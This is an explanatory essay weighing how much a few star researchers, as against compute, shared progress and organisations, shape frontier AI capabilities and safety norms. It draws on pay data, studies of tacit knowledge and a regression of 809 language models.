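# How much do a few star researchers determine where frontier AI capabilities and safety norms go?

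## The researchers, their employers and the question

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies employ thousands of researchers and engineers, a few of whom earn tens of millions of dollars a year and often move between rivals. People disagree about how much the course of AI depends on those few, and how much it depends on computing power, organisations, commercial incentives and law. The answer matters because a government that wants to slow, speed up or steer AI has to choose whether to concentrate on chips or on people.

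### What a frontier lab does

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train one, a lab gives it examples or tasks, measures how badly it does, and nudges the numbers so that it does slightly better, repeating this many billions of times. "Compute" means the calculating power this takes, and training compute is the number of calculations that go into one model. Labs also need compute to try out ideas and to run finished models for customers. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, a young lab with no customers can devote most of its chips to research, if it can get enough of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the prospectus Anthropic issued before selling shares to the public, put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

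A full-scale training run costs too much to repeat for every new idea, so researchers test ideas on small models and predict which will still work on a large one. They choose the data, the model's design and the tasks it is trained on. They also decide whose experiments get chips, and whether an odd result is a bug or a discovery. People in the field call skill at these judgments research taste. Better taste raises a lab's effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for how efficiently the lab's methods turn it into performance. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the calculations, it doubles the lab's effective compute without more chips.

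Researchers also help decide which precautions to take, such as which dangerous abilities to test a model for, how bad a result has to be to delay a release, and how closely to monitor a model in use. Executives, boards and regulators constrain these choices. Many of the choices rest on a safety norm, a shared expectation in a lab or across the industry about which precautions people take, whether or not any law requires them. For example, if engineers at a lab would be shocked to see a model released without tests of whether it can help people make bioweapons, that lab has a safety norm, even if nobody has written it down.

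### Stars and what they know

A star researcher is one whose output, influence or pay is far above that of most peers. Each study defines stars differently, by citations, patents, prizes or earnings. Defining them by earnings identifies the people employers bid for, who may not be the people who contributed most.

Much of what a researcher knows is codified in papers, code or documents, which anyone with access can copy without the author. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people have not written down and pass on mainly by working together. Beyond papers and code, the most coveted researchers offer judgment about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to recruit other scientists, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). When a researcher resigns, the lab keeps the codified knowledge. How much of the tacit knowledge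 it loses depends on how many colleagues had already learned it.

### The question as a counterfactual

A 2017 Google paper with eight authors introduced the transformer, the model design on which today's large language models are based. The eight researchers' counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them, rather than everything that others have since built on the design. If another group would have published an equivalent design a year later, the eight brought the field forward by about a year, however important the design.

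Let C(t) be the capability of the best models at date t, and C₀(t) what it would have been without a given person. That person's counterfactual effect at that date is C(t) − C₀(t). The effect can also be expressed as the delay d for which C₀(t + d) = C(t), which is how much later the world would have reached the same capability without them. An effect can be large but brief, if rivals soon close the gap, or small but lasting. Precautions have no such scale, so we have to ask a cruder question, such as whether a particular practice, like testing by outsiders before release, would exist at this date without this person.

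"Without" a researcher can also mean several things. If a researcher leaves a lab and retires, the lab loses some judgment but keeps the code, the chips and the colleagues. If they move to a rival, one lab loses and another gains, and the field as a whole may go no slower, or may even speed up if they bring methods the rival lacked. If they had never entered the field, their papers, students and recruits would be missing as well, but somebody else would have held the job. The fair comparison is then with the next-best candidate in the same job with the same chips, because comparing with an unfilled job exaggerates the difference the researcher made.

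One person can change three things:

- **The speed of progress:** how soon a given capability arrives anywhere.
- **The direction of progress:** which methods, capabilities and precautions people develop at all.
- **The lead:** which lab gets there first.

A researcher can affect which lab leads, how fast the field moves or what direction it takes, sometimes without affecting all three. A defection may reorder the labs within months without changing the speed of the whole field. A researcher who persuades a lab to adopt a new test before release changes the direction of the work, perhaps without slowing it. If some labs are more careful than others, a change in who leads may also alter which precautions the most powerful models get.

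Nobody can observe C₀, so the best evidence comes from mobility shocks, which are events outside a researcher's control, such as a dismissal or a change of law, that force people to move or prevent them from moving. Ordinary job moves are weaker evidence because people choose them. For example, a researcher may leave a lab because it is already in trouble.

### The labour market

The most detailed American data come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which links researchers' publication records to the earnings reports that employers file for unemployment insurance. These reports made it possible to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, including those who stopped publishing. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means every employer outside higher education, so it includes hospitals as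 well as companies like Google.

Pay for top AI researchers rose much faster in industry than in academia between 2001 and 2021. A researcher at the threshold of industry's best-paid 1% earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, both in 2015 dollars, while the equivalent academic's pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000. This gap between industry and academia grew by 400% in AI, compared with 75% among scientists in general. The industry figures are probably too low, since the records leave out unexercised stock options.

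More researchers left universities as the gap widened. Akcigit and colleagues put the yearly departure rate at 2.2% around the start of the 2010s and 3.4% by the early 2020s. Among researchers under 40, all the growth after 2017 came from moves to large, old firms, those with at least 1,000 staff and at least 20 years old. Moves to smaller or younger firms stayed flat.

Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who left for industry with others of similar age and field who moved to another university. Three years after the move, those who joined industry were publishing 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison implied, and earning 63% more. Their patenting rose by 530%, from a low base. Comparing two groups of movers avoids the problem that people who change jobs differ from those who stay. It cannot rule out that those who chose industry already planned to publish less, though the two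 groups' output had followed similar trends before the move.

The drop in papers bears directly on the counterfactual question. Work that researchers would once have written up and published now stays inside a company, some of it only in their heads, which makes them worth more to a rival. Outsiders also lose sight of researchers' output at about the time those researchers join the firms that matter most.

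In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) isolate one signal that firms may use in hiring, the acceptance of a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR is among the three most influential AI conferences, and it publishes referee reports on rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Referees score each paper from 1 to 10. Most papers averaging below 5 are rejected and more than 80% of those above 6.5 are accepted, but in between, the decision depends a good deal on which editor handles the paper. Miserocchi and colleagues took about 18,000 authors who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, excluded those already at a top firm, and weighted the rejected authors so that as a group they resembled the accepted ones in referee scores, education and job history.

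Acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm by 2.9 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two. The effect reached 9.4 points by the third year for students and postdocs but stayed near 2 for established academics. Accepted papers still averaged 0.38 points more from referees after the weighting, so part of the effect may reflect better work. The "top firms" are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

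Even so, the result suggests that luck helps decide who gets in. For many junior hires at Google, there was probably a nearly equal candidate whose paper went to a less friendly editor. Any one of those hires likely made little difference, because a substitute was available. The few researchers at the very top may be harder to replace, but averages over thousands of first-time authors cannot show whether they are.

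Studies of what researchers publish after moving to industry have mixed results. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry, and that their later research tended to be less novel and less influential. Miserocchi and colleagues also found that output fell, but that researchers who moved to top firms became more likely to produce AI papers in the top tenth by citations. Both teams could count only work that employers allowed to be published, so neither study covers what researchers contributed to unpublished training runs.

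### Pay and churn since 2025

The payroll records end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and top pay has since risen far above what they show. In 2025, Meta offered recruits to its new superintelligence group as much as $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Ordinary staff are well paid too, with OpenAI employees receiving $1.5 million in stock on average, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by the recruitment site TalentProfile. But Anthropic's compute commitments alone would cover more than 2,600 packages of the size Meta offered. A lab spending that much on compute can justify a huge salary for someone who would use its chips only slightly better, so the salary is weak evidence that nobody else could do the job.

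Moves between labs have become routine. Luke Metz left OpenAI for the startup Thinking Machines in 2024, rejoined OpenAI in early 2026 and went to Meta that August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the data firm Zeki showing that Google DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to one. Researchers told Axios that, besides money, they care about access to compute and influence over what gets built (*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*).

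There is no agreed count of these moves. The website Keenable has three machine-compiled tallies of press reports, all covering the period since January 2025, and their totals differ. *Meta drew the largest share of reported frontier-lab researcher moves since 2025* lists 19 moves. *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* lists 33 and is limited to direct moves among five labs. *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* lists 51 and includes more organisations and more kinds of technical staff. Zeki tracks 20,900 people at ten companies, so the moves reported in the press are a tiny sample. They also involve famous researchers, which makes them a poor guide to how often a typical researcher changes employer.

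### Three views

There are three main views of what drives frontier AI, and each leads to predictions we can check against evidence. More than one could be right, since compute might determine the speed of progress while something else determines the precautions.

On the view that **stars decide**, a few people's taste and tacit knowledge determine which ideas work and which norms take hold. If so, suddenly losing one of them should leave a gap for years, and a lab that hires one should visibly gain.

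One view is that **the supply of compute determines progress**, because good ideas are plentiful or soon shared. If so, labs with similar compute should reach similar capabilities at similar times, whoever works there, and the absence of any one inventor should delay the field by only months.

On the view that **organisations decide**, results come from teams, routines, management and incentives that no individual can take to a new job. If so, stars should do worse after changing employer unless their colleagues come too, and a lab's precautions should remain in place after the people who first argued for them leave.

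## The case that a few researchers decide

The argument that stars decide the course of frontier AI has four premises. Researchers differ enormously in skill. Much of that skill is tacit, so a lab can get it only by hiring the person. Compute is too scarce for labs to test every idea, so someone has to judge which ideas are worth testing. And strong researchers follow other strong researchers, so one hire or departure leads to others. These premises depend on each other, because differences in skill would matter little if anyone could learn the best researchers' methods from a paper, and a lab with enough compute to run every experiment would have little need for good judgment about which to run.

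### How unequal researchers are

In 1926 Alfred Lotka observed that 6% of physicists had produced more than half of all physics papers. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) report in *How stars matter* that star researchers have remained about as important ever since.

Scientists' output depends on more than skill, though, because famous scientists also get more money, more students and more favorable readings of their work. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The task force's announcements of new proposals sometimes hid co-authors' names behind "et al.", and whether readers could see a famous name significantly affected a proposal's chance of publication.

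Still, there is reason to expect large differences in real skill too. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from a group that studies trends in AI, points out that research draws on several skills, such as inventing algorithms, writing reliable code and coordinating large numbers of chips. If the effects of these skills multiply rather than add, modest advantages in each produce a large advantage overall. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of five skills would be about 7.6 times as productive (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). But a team can divide the work, so a lab that puts a specialist on each task does not need one person who is good at all five.

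### Knowledge that people carry

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. He summarized it by saying that we know more than we can tell. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle cannot say how they do it, and nobody learns to ride from a list of instructions.

The sociologist Harry Collins showed how much this matters in a laboratory. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how a new gas laser spread after a Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. The TEA laser worked at atmospheric pressure, where electricity tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. It was small and cheap, and anyone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed their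 staff. He later interviewed staff at the North American laboratories that had passed on the technique.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, despite a considerable literature. The people who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had a working one, or had taken on someone who had worked there. One group built what seemed to them an exact copy, could not get it to work, and gave up.

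Secrecy explains some of this, since scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more. But even open laboratories could not pass on everything, because they did not know which features of their own laser mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins described a heavy capacitor that had to sit close to the top electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, and the longer lead would stop the laser from working. Other details mattered less than people thought. One laboratory could not machine the electrodes as precisely as seemed necessary, while an American team successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

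Many different people could pass on this knowledge, which is a problem for the star view. Only four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved a long-term move, and visits and phone calls were enough for the rest. The study is good evidence that laboratories need experienced people, but much weaker evidence that it matters who those people are. British and French laboratories were also no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, although their researchers seem not to have thought of the simpler design.

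Nuclear weapons are a better example, because far fewer people know how to design them. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could, in effect, uninvent the bomb. After disarmament, the practical skill of designing weapons would die with the designers unless they trained successors, even though the physics would remain in textbooks. Anyone who wanted to recover that skill would have to repeat something like the original invention.

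Part of their evidence is how long it took to copy the bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Stalin gave the project top priority, but Soviet physicists still needed four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Some of the delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, even though several British scientists had worked on the American project. The British case fits poorly with the view that a few stars decide the outcome, because having a few people with first-hand experience was not enough to make the job quick.

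MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who had computer programs of up to a million lines and decades of test explosions to check them against. The designers insisted that the programs did not replace human judgment. In the longer academic version of the argument, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), one interviewee estimated that the programs account for 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50%. MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced designers in the United States at no more than a few dozen. Frontier AI may be in a similar position, where good theory and tools still leave a gap for experienced people to fill.

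The history of the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first bombs, supports both sides. Its physicists struggled with implosion, in which explosives squeeze plutonium until a chain reaction starts, because their approach was too mathematical. Most of the intuitive understanding they needed reportedly came from discussions with one British expert on fluids, Geoffrey Taylor. But the laboratory, first planned for 43 people including secretaries, had a technical staff of about 3,000 within three years. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the bombs were the products of a complex organisation rather than of individuals.

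Newcomers can also get further from public sources than the uninvention argument might suggest. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment in which an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists, with no weapons experience or access to secrets, to design a bomb. They produced a credible design, but they did not have to build it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi had accepted that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. Tacit knowledge probably matters most to those who want the best possible version of a technology, as frontier labs do.

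AI differs from lasers and bombs in that code can be copied perfectly. A researcher who joins a rival with the right program could in principle run it the same day, though taking it would usually be illegal. But the researcher may not be able to tell from the program why its developers chose those settings, which alternatives failed, or what to change when a larger training run goes wrong. The tacit knowledge in AI research is therefore likely to be more about judgment than the craft of making a device work.

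### Where biotechnology firms began

The largest study in support of the star view, published by Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer in 1998, examined where American biotechnology firms began. *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* (Zucker and Darby, 1998) defines a star as anyone who by 1990 had recorded more than 40 discoveries of genetic sequences or written at least 20 articles reporting them. The 327 people who met this definition published almost 22 times as many articles as the average scientist in their field, according to Grabmeier, in *Biotech Firms Develop Where Star Scientists Worked, Study Shows*. The team used the addresses on the articles to locate each star, then compared these places with the locations of 751 American firms active in biotechnology in 1990. Of these, 511 were new firms, 150 were new units of existing firms, and 90 did not fit clearly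 into either group.

The firms clustered where the stars worked. Federal research money and prestigious universities also attracted firms, but the stars had an effect in addition to theirs. Local venture capital made no difference once the team accounted for the other factors, which led Brewer to conclude that the companies went to the scientists rather than the other way around.

Zucker and Darby found that Californian biotechnology firms near star scientists had more products in development, but the whole advantage came from firms whose own staff had written papers with the stars. Nearby firms did not benefit simply by overhearing good ideas at seminars and in bars. Nine of the ten most valuable new biotechnology firms in the United States had staff who had written papers with stars by 1985. This fits Collins's finding that people pick up new techniques by working with those who already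 have them.

Some of the study's stars may have become stars partly because a firm helped them. The study counted discoveries up to 1990, when the industry was already well under way, and Zucker and Darby found that scientists published more while they had ties to firms. The study also explains where firms began, but not whether the industry would have arrived later without these 327 people. If a few of them had taken jobs in Chicago, some firms might have opened there on the same date.

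Zucker and Darby expected the stars' advantage to fade. New techniques are valuable while only the discoverers and their collaborators know them, but eventually any reputable graduate programme teaches them. The stars' influence also depends on institutions. In Japan, where national university professors could not start firms on the side and new firms had little access to venture capital, the location of stars mattered less and the existing economic structure mattered more.

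### Few experiments and the taste to choose them

Labs cannot test every idea at scale, so they prize research taste. Some researchers are known for "yolo runs", in which they make many ambitious changes to a model at once and trust their intuition that the changes will work together. A more cautious researcher would test six changes in six separate runs. If the bold researcher is usually right, the lab saves most of that compute.

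Epoch AI illustrates the value of taste with a lab that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A star can draw insights from three of the ten, and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring more of the very good researchers does not help much, because they all find the same two insights and miss the third.

Suppose a star researcher learns three things from ten experiments, while a very good researcher learns two. A lab could also get the third insight by buying enough compute for the very good researcher to run fifteen experiments, so the star's taste is worth as much as 50% more compute for experiments. That value grows with the compute budget. At a lab that spends $1 billion a year on experiments, it would be $500 million a year.

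But the example depends heavily on assuming that the very good researchers all learn the same things. If each instead had an independent one-in-five chance of learning something from any given experiment, the chance that two of them both learned nothing from it would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Together they would find 3.6 insights on average, more than the star. Real researchers fall between complete overlap and independence. They read the same papers and talk to each other, so they overlap a good deal, but a second strong researcher would probably notice some things the first had missed. How replaceable a star is depends as much on this overlap as on the star's ability, and nobody seems to have measured that overlap inside a frontier lab.

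### Stars attract other strong people

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper with seven others, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of the team at the startup Character.ai. Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he would join Anthropic. Axios noted that one or two such hires can spur others, and that a major departure can lead to more.

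The best measurement of this effect comes from evolutionary biology. Agrawal and colleagues followed 140 university departments from 1980 to 2008 and compared those that hired a star with those that did not, before and after the star arrived. Output per scientist rose by 46%. Most of the gain came from later recruits, whose average quality rose by more than 64%. Scientists already in the department gained nothing overall. Those working on topics close to the star's became more productive, while the rest did relatively worse, perhaps because money and posts went to the star's area.

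Agrawal and colleagues caution that a department on the rise, or one with a large new donation, might hire both a star and good junior scientists without the star's arrival leading to the other hires. Their further checks are consistent with the star causing the better hiring but do not prove it. They also think the gains are mostly redistribution, because a strong recruit who follows a star to one department is lost to another. If AI works the same way, stars have more influence over which lab leads than over how fast the field moves.

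The effect was strongest outside the highest-ranked departments. A star might therefore help a struggling or new lab more than one that researchers already want to join.

Recruitment could also affect precautions. Axios reported that top researchers deciding where to work consider whether a lab's leaders will use their power responsibly. A star known for insisting on careful testing might attract people who care about the same thing, and so change a lab's safety norms without persuading anyone already there. This is plausible, but the biology study measured only publications, so it provides no evidence about norms.

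### Why a small edge can earn a fortune

People often cite the pay of top AI researchers as proof of how exceptional they are. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, the best-paid earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues at frontier labs, and perhaps over a hundred times as much as an average postdoc. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained why such gaps can appear even when people differ only slightly in ability. Rosen called this the superstar effect, and it requires two conditions:

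- **Reach:** one person's work can serve a very large market.
- **No substitution by numbers:** several slightly worse people cannot together replace one better person.

Sprinting meets both conditions. Billions of people can watch one race, and slower runners can't combine their speed to win it. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and few people remember who came second. A plumber, by contrast, can fix only one sink at a time. In American data, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

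A star researcher's decisions can affect all of a lab's customers, because the lab serves them the same few models. Suppose a lab earns $20 billion a year, and a 1% better model would bring in 1% more revenue. If a star's decisions make the model 1% better than the next-best candidate's would, the star adds $200 million a year in revenue. Even if serving the extra customers costs half of that, the lab could pay the star $100 million a year more than the other candidate and break even. By the same arithmetic, a plumber who does $200,000 of work a year and is 1% better than a competitor adds $2,000.

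The lab will pay that much only if it has no cheaper way to get the same improvement. If two researchers on $1 million each could match the star, nobody would offer the star much more than $2 million. That is why the overlap between researchers matters so much in the ten-experiment example. A rival also has to be willing to bid for the star, or the lab can keep most of the gain.

The superstar effect explains why stars are paid so much, but it also weakens the case for their influence. If a 1% edge can justify an extra $100 million, then that pay is not evidence of a larger edge. If the edge is a 1% gain in effective compute, and the lab's effective compute doubles every year, then a star worth an extra $100 million to the lab brings its capabilities forward by only about five days.

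Pay may also reflect things other than research skill. Labs believe they are racing for a prize that could be worth trillions of dollars a year. If the prize is $10 trillion, raising a lab's chance of winning by one in 100,000 is worth $100 million, even if the gain comes entirely at a rival's expense. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run, though any colleague who saw those results could take them to a rival just as well. Many stars manage teams too, and Epoch AI expects this part of the job to pay even better as researchers manage large numbers of AI agents. Labs may also overestimate how much researchers differ. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality, because existing tests use small, isolated tasks instead of the long, messy projects that labs run.

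Defenders of the star view can accept nearly all of this. Even if high pay does not prove a large difference in ability, the difference may still be large. The argument from tacit knowledge, scarce compute and recruitment does not depend on pay. The objection about management is also weaker than it looks, because someone who decides what fifty researchers work on has more influence than someone who works alone. If good taste is rare, that influence makes the star's counterfactual effect larger.

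The best reply is that an advantage in research can compound, unlike a sprinter's 0.12 seconds, because a better method becomes the starting point for the next one. Suppose a lab's effective compute would double every year without the star but grow by a factor of 2.2 with the star. The star would put the lab 10% ahead after one year and 61% ahead after five, which is worth about eight months of progress at the slower rate. The lab gains this much only if the star keeps being right year after year. The field as a whole gains this much only if, in addition, nobody else would have found the same methods in the meantime.

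## The case that compute and shared progress decide

People who think compute determines where frontier AI goes can accept that some researchers are much better than others, but they argue that these differences matter little next to the growth in compute, and that most good methods soon reach every lab. They expect that a lab would fall only slightly behind if it lost its star researchers but kept its chips, and that it would be unable to compete without chips even if it hired stars.

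### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for this view is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing amounts of computation had beaten methods with human expertise built in.

In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs beat the best Go players by combining large-scale search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, systems designed around phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used less knowledge of language and more computation. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and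 simple shapes, but neural networks now learn what to look for.

Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because they treat the compute available to them as fixed. Building in expertise would then be one of the few ways to improve a system, and it does help at first. But compute soon becomes much cheaper, and systems built this way are often hard to scale up. If a star's ideas also help at first but matter less as compute grows, each one gives a lab only a modest lead. At a lab whose training compute quadruples every year, an idea that doubles effective compute brings capabilities forward by six months, or less if the idea stops helping at larger scales.

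But Sutton wrote about methods, and somebody had to invent search and learning methods that could use more compute, and to back them while most experts in chess and Go were working on something else. Recognising which ideas will keep improving with scale may be part of research taste. Sutton did not ask whether other people would have found the winning methods anyway. His four examples are also all successes, so we can't tell from them how often researchers scaled up a simple method and got nowhere.

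*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its own models in research, makes a newer version of the argument. Big ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic therefore considers large-scale research progress "mostly a function of tools and resources".

### What 809 models show

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of the difference in their performance came from compute, how much from methods the whole field shares, and how much from "secret sauce", meaning techniques that only one developer has. It measures performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, corrected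 for lucky guesses.

Their method was a regression, which finds the equation that best fits the data:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score as a fraction, so y / (1 − y) is the odds of a correct answer and the left-hand side is the log-odds. Log-odds suit test scores because no model can exceed 100%, and each extra point becomes harder to gain near the top. β₀ is a constant, and the other terms on the right are the possible sources of performance:

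- **Compute, β log₁₀(c):** c is the model's training compute. Mertens and colleagues estimated it as six times the number of adjustable numbers in the model times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data.
- **Shared progress, δ:** how much better models from a later period do than models from the first period, given the same compute and developer.
- **The developer effect, ν:** how much better one developer's models do than those of small developers, given the same compute and period.
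- **The model-level residual, ε:** whatever the other terms leave unexplained about a particular model.

The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds about 0.79 to the log-odds. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, or log-odds of zero. Ten times the training compute would raise its odds to e^0.789, or about 2.2 to 1, and its score to 2.2 / 3.2, or about 69%. Another tenfold increase would raise its score to 83%.

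The same coefficient converts the other effects into compute. For example, models from the last period, which began in July 2024, scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first, which ended in September 2023. Since 10^(0.692 / 0.789) is about 7.5, shared progress had the same effect as using about 7.5 times the compute. Developer effects varied more. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently.

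Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model in the first period of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute contributed 2.9, which is more than the whole gain, while shared progress contributed 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. The model-level residual subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 made poorer use of its compute than Llama 2 did, relative to each developer's usual standard. In a related calculation, compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. That percentage is harder to interpret than the change between the two models, because log compute has no natural zero and the result depends partly on where the calculation starts.

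Away from the frontier, compute mattered less. Across all 809 models, it explained 32% of the variation in scores, while developer effects explained 14% and 47% remained unexplained. Better methods mostly helped developers build good small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, with shared progress and developers' own proprietary methods contributing about equally.

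### How much did frontier compute really grow?

The frontier result depends on a roughly 5,000-fold increase in compute between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. That figure is probably far too high a measure of how fast the frontier moved. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, four months before Llama 2, so the comparison starts from a model that was already behind. The compute figures for leading closed models are also outsiders' estimates, because companies no longer publish their own.

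*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, compute would have risen about tenfold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. By the regression's coefficient, a tenfold rise adds 0.79 to the log-odds, compared with 0.7 from shared progress, so compute would still be the largest single source of improvement, by a small margin.

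Estimates based on newer measures of capability also give compute a smaller share. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons, with a plausible range of 31% to 71%, and that compute accounts for the rest. Tadepalli also combines four estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency on a fixed task and gets about 2.5 times, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. How much ideas contribute is therefore very uncertain, and attributing those ideas to particular researchers adds more uncertainty.

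Part of the disagreement comes from which models each estimate covers. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because nobody had published how much compute they use to do this. When they added the ten excluded models, their estimate of how much frontier progress depended on scale fell, though scale remained the most important factor. Reasoning models have since become standard at the frontier. If a few people's judgment got labs to pursue them early, the main estimates would miss one of the best examples of what star researchers contribute.

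### Where a star would appear in the regression

The regression has no term for people, so a star's contribution must end up in the other terms. Suppose a researcher invents a better training method. If the lab keeps it secret and uses it in all its models, the gain becomes part of the developer effect. If the lab publishes it and everyone adopts it, the gain becomes part of shared progress, even if no one else would have thought of it for years. If the lab uses it in only one model, the gain becomes part of the residual.

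The developer effect reflects a lab's data, its engineering, and any larger models it uses to train smaller ones, as well as its star researchers, so it doesn't isolate the stars' influence. Mertens and colleagues estimated one effect per developer for the whole period, so if a star arrived halfway through, much of the resulting change would appear in the residuals.

Those residuals are large. At the major developers, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th, after accounting for the developer and the period. On a harder mathematics test, the ratio was 186. Individual judgment could explain much of this spread, since a lab has largely the same staff, code and culture from one model to the next. But a developer may also tune one model for exams and another for conversation, and some training runs go badly. To separate the influence of individuals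 from these other causes, a researcher would need to know who made the main decisions on each model, and labs don't publish that information.

Stars may also affect how much compute a lab can use. Investors may put more money into a lab because of who works there, and good engineers can keep a training run going on more chips than a weaker team could manage. Researchers also told Axios that access to compute helps them decide where to work. If the labs with the most compute also have the best people, some of the apparent effect of compute is due to those people.

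The regression gives mixed support to the prediction that labs with similar compute will build similarly capable models. For the 61 larger models from major developers, the coefficients imply that OpenAI and Anthropic were within a factor of two in compute efficiency, but that Meta needed about 50 times as much compute as xAI for the same score. The exact ratio is unreliable because there are few models from each developer and the compute figures for closed models are estimates. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain if labs' methods make little difference.

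Even if compute explains most of the progress over time, a star could decide which lab leads. If every leading lab increases its compute tenfold, they all improve but none gains an advantage. Doubling one lab's efficiency would then lift a score of 84.6% to about 87.4%. That gain is small compared with two years of progress, but it may put the lab ahead. How long the advantage lasts depends on how soon rivals rediscover or copy the method.

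### When can compute replace researchers?

Economists often describe research as a process with two inputs, compute for experiments (K) and researchers' labour (L). A common formula for combining them is:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a lab can make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. If σ is above 1, labour can substitute well for compute. If σ is close to zero, more of either input is nearly useless without more of the other.

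To see the difference, start with one unit of each input and γ = ½, so that research effort is 1. Then increase labour while compute stays fixed:

| Elasticity (σ) | Labour doubled | Labour × 10 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.61 | No limit |

How σ affects a star's value depends on what makes the star good. Some stars mainly get more done in a day, so hiring one is like adding labour. If σ is high, such a star is valuable, but so are extra ordinary researchers or chips, and the lab can choose whichever is cheapest. If σ is low, neither the star nor the extra researchers achieve much until the lab has more compute. Other stars mainly choose better experiments, so hiring one is like adding compute. If σ is low, no number of ordinary researchers can replace them. A lab should therefore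 pay more for skill at choosing experiments, and less for speed, when experiments are scarcer.

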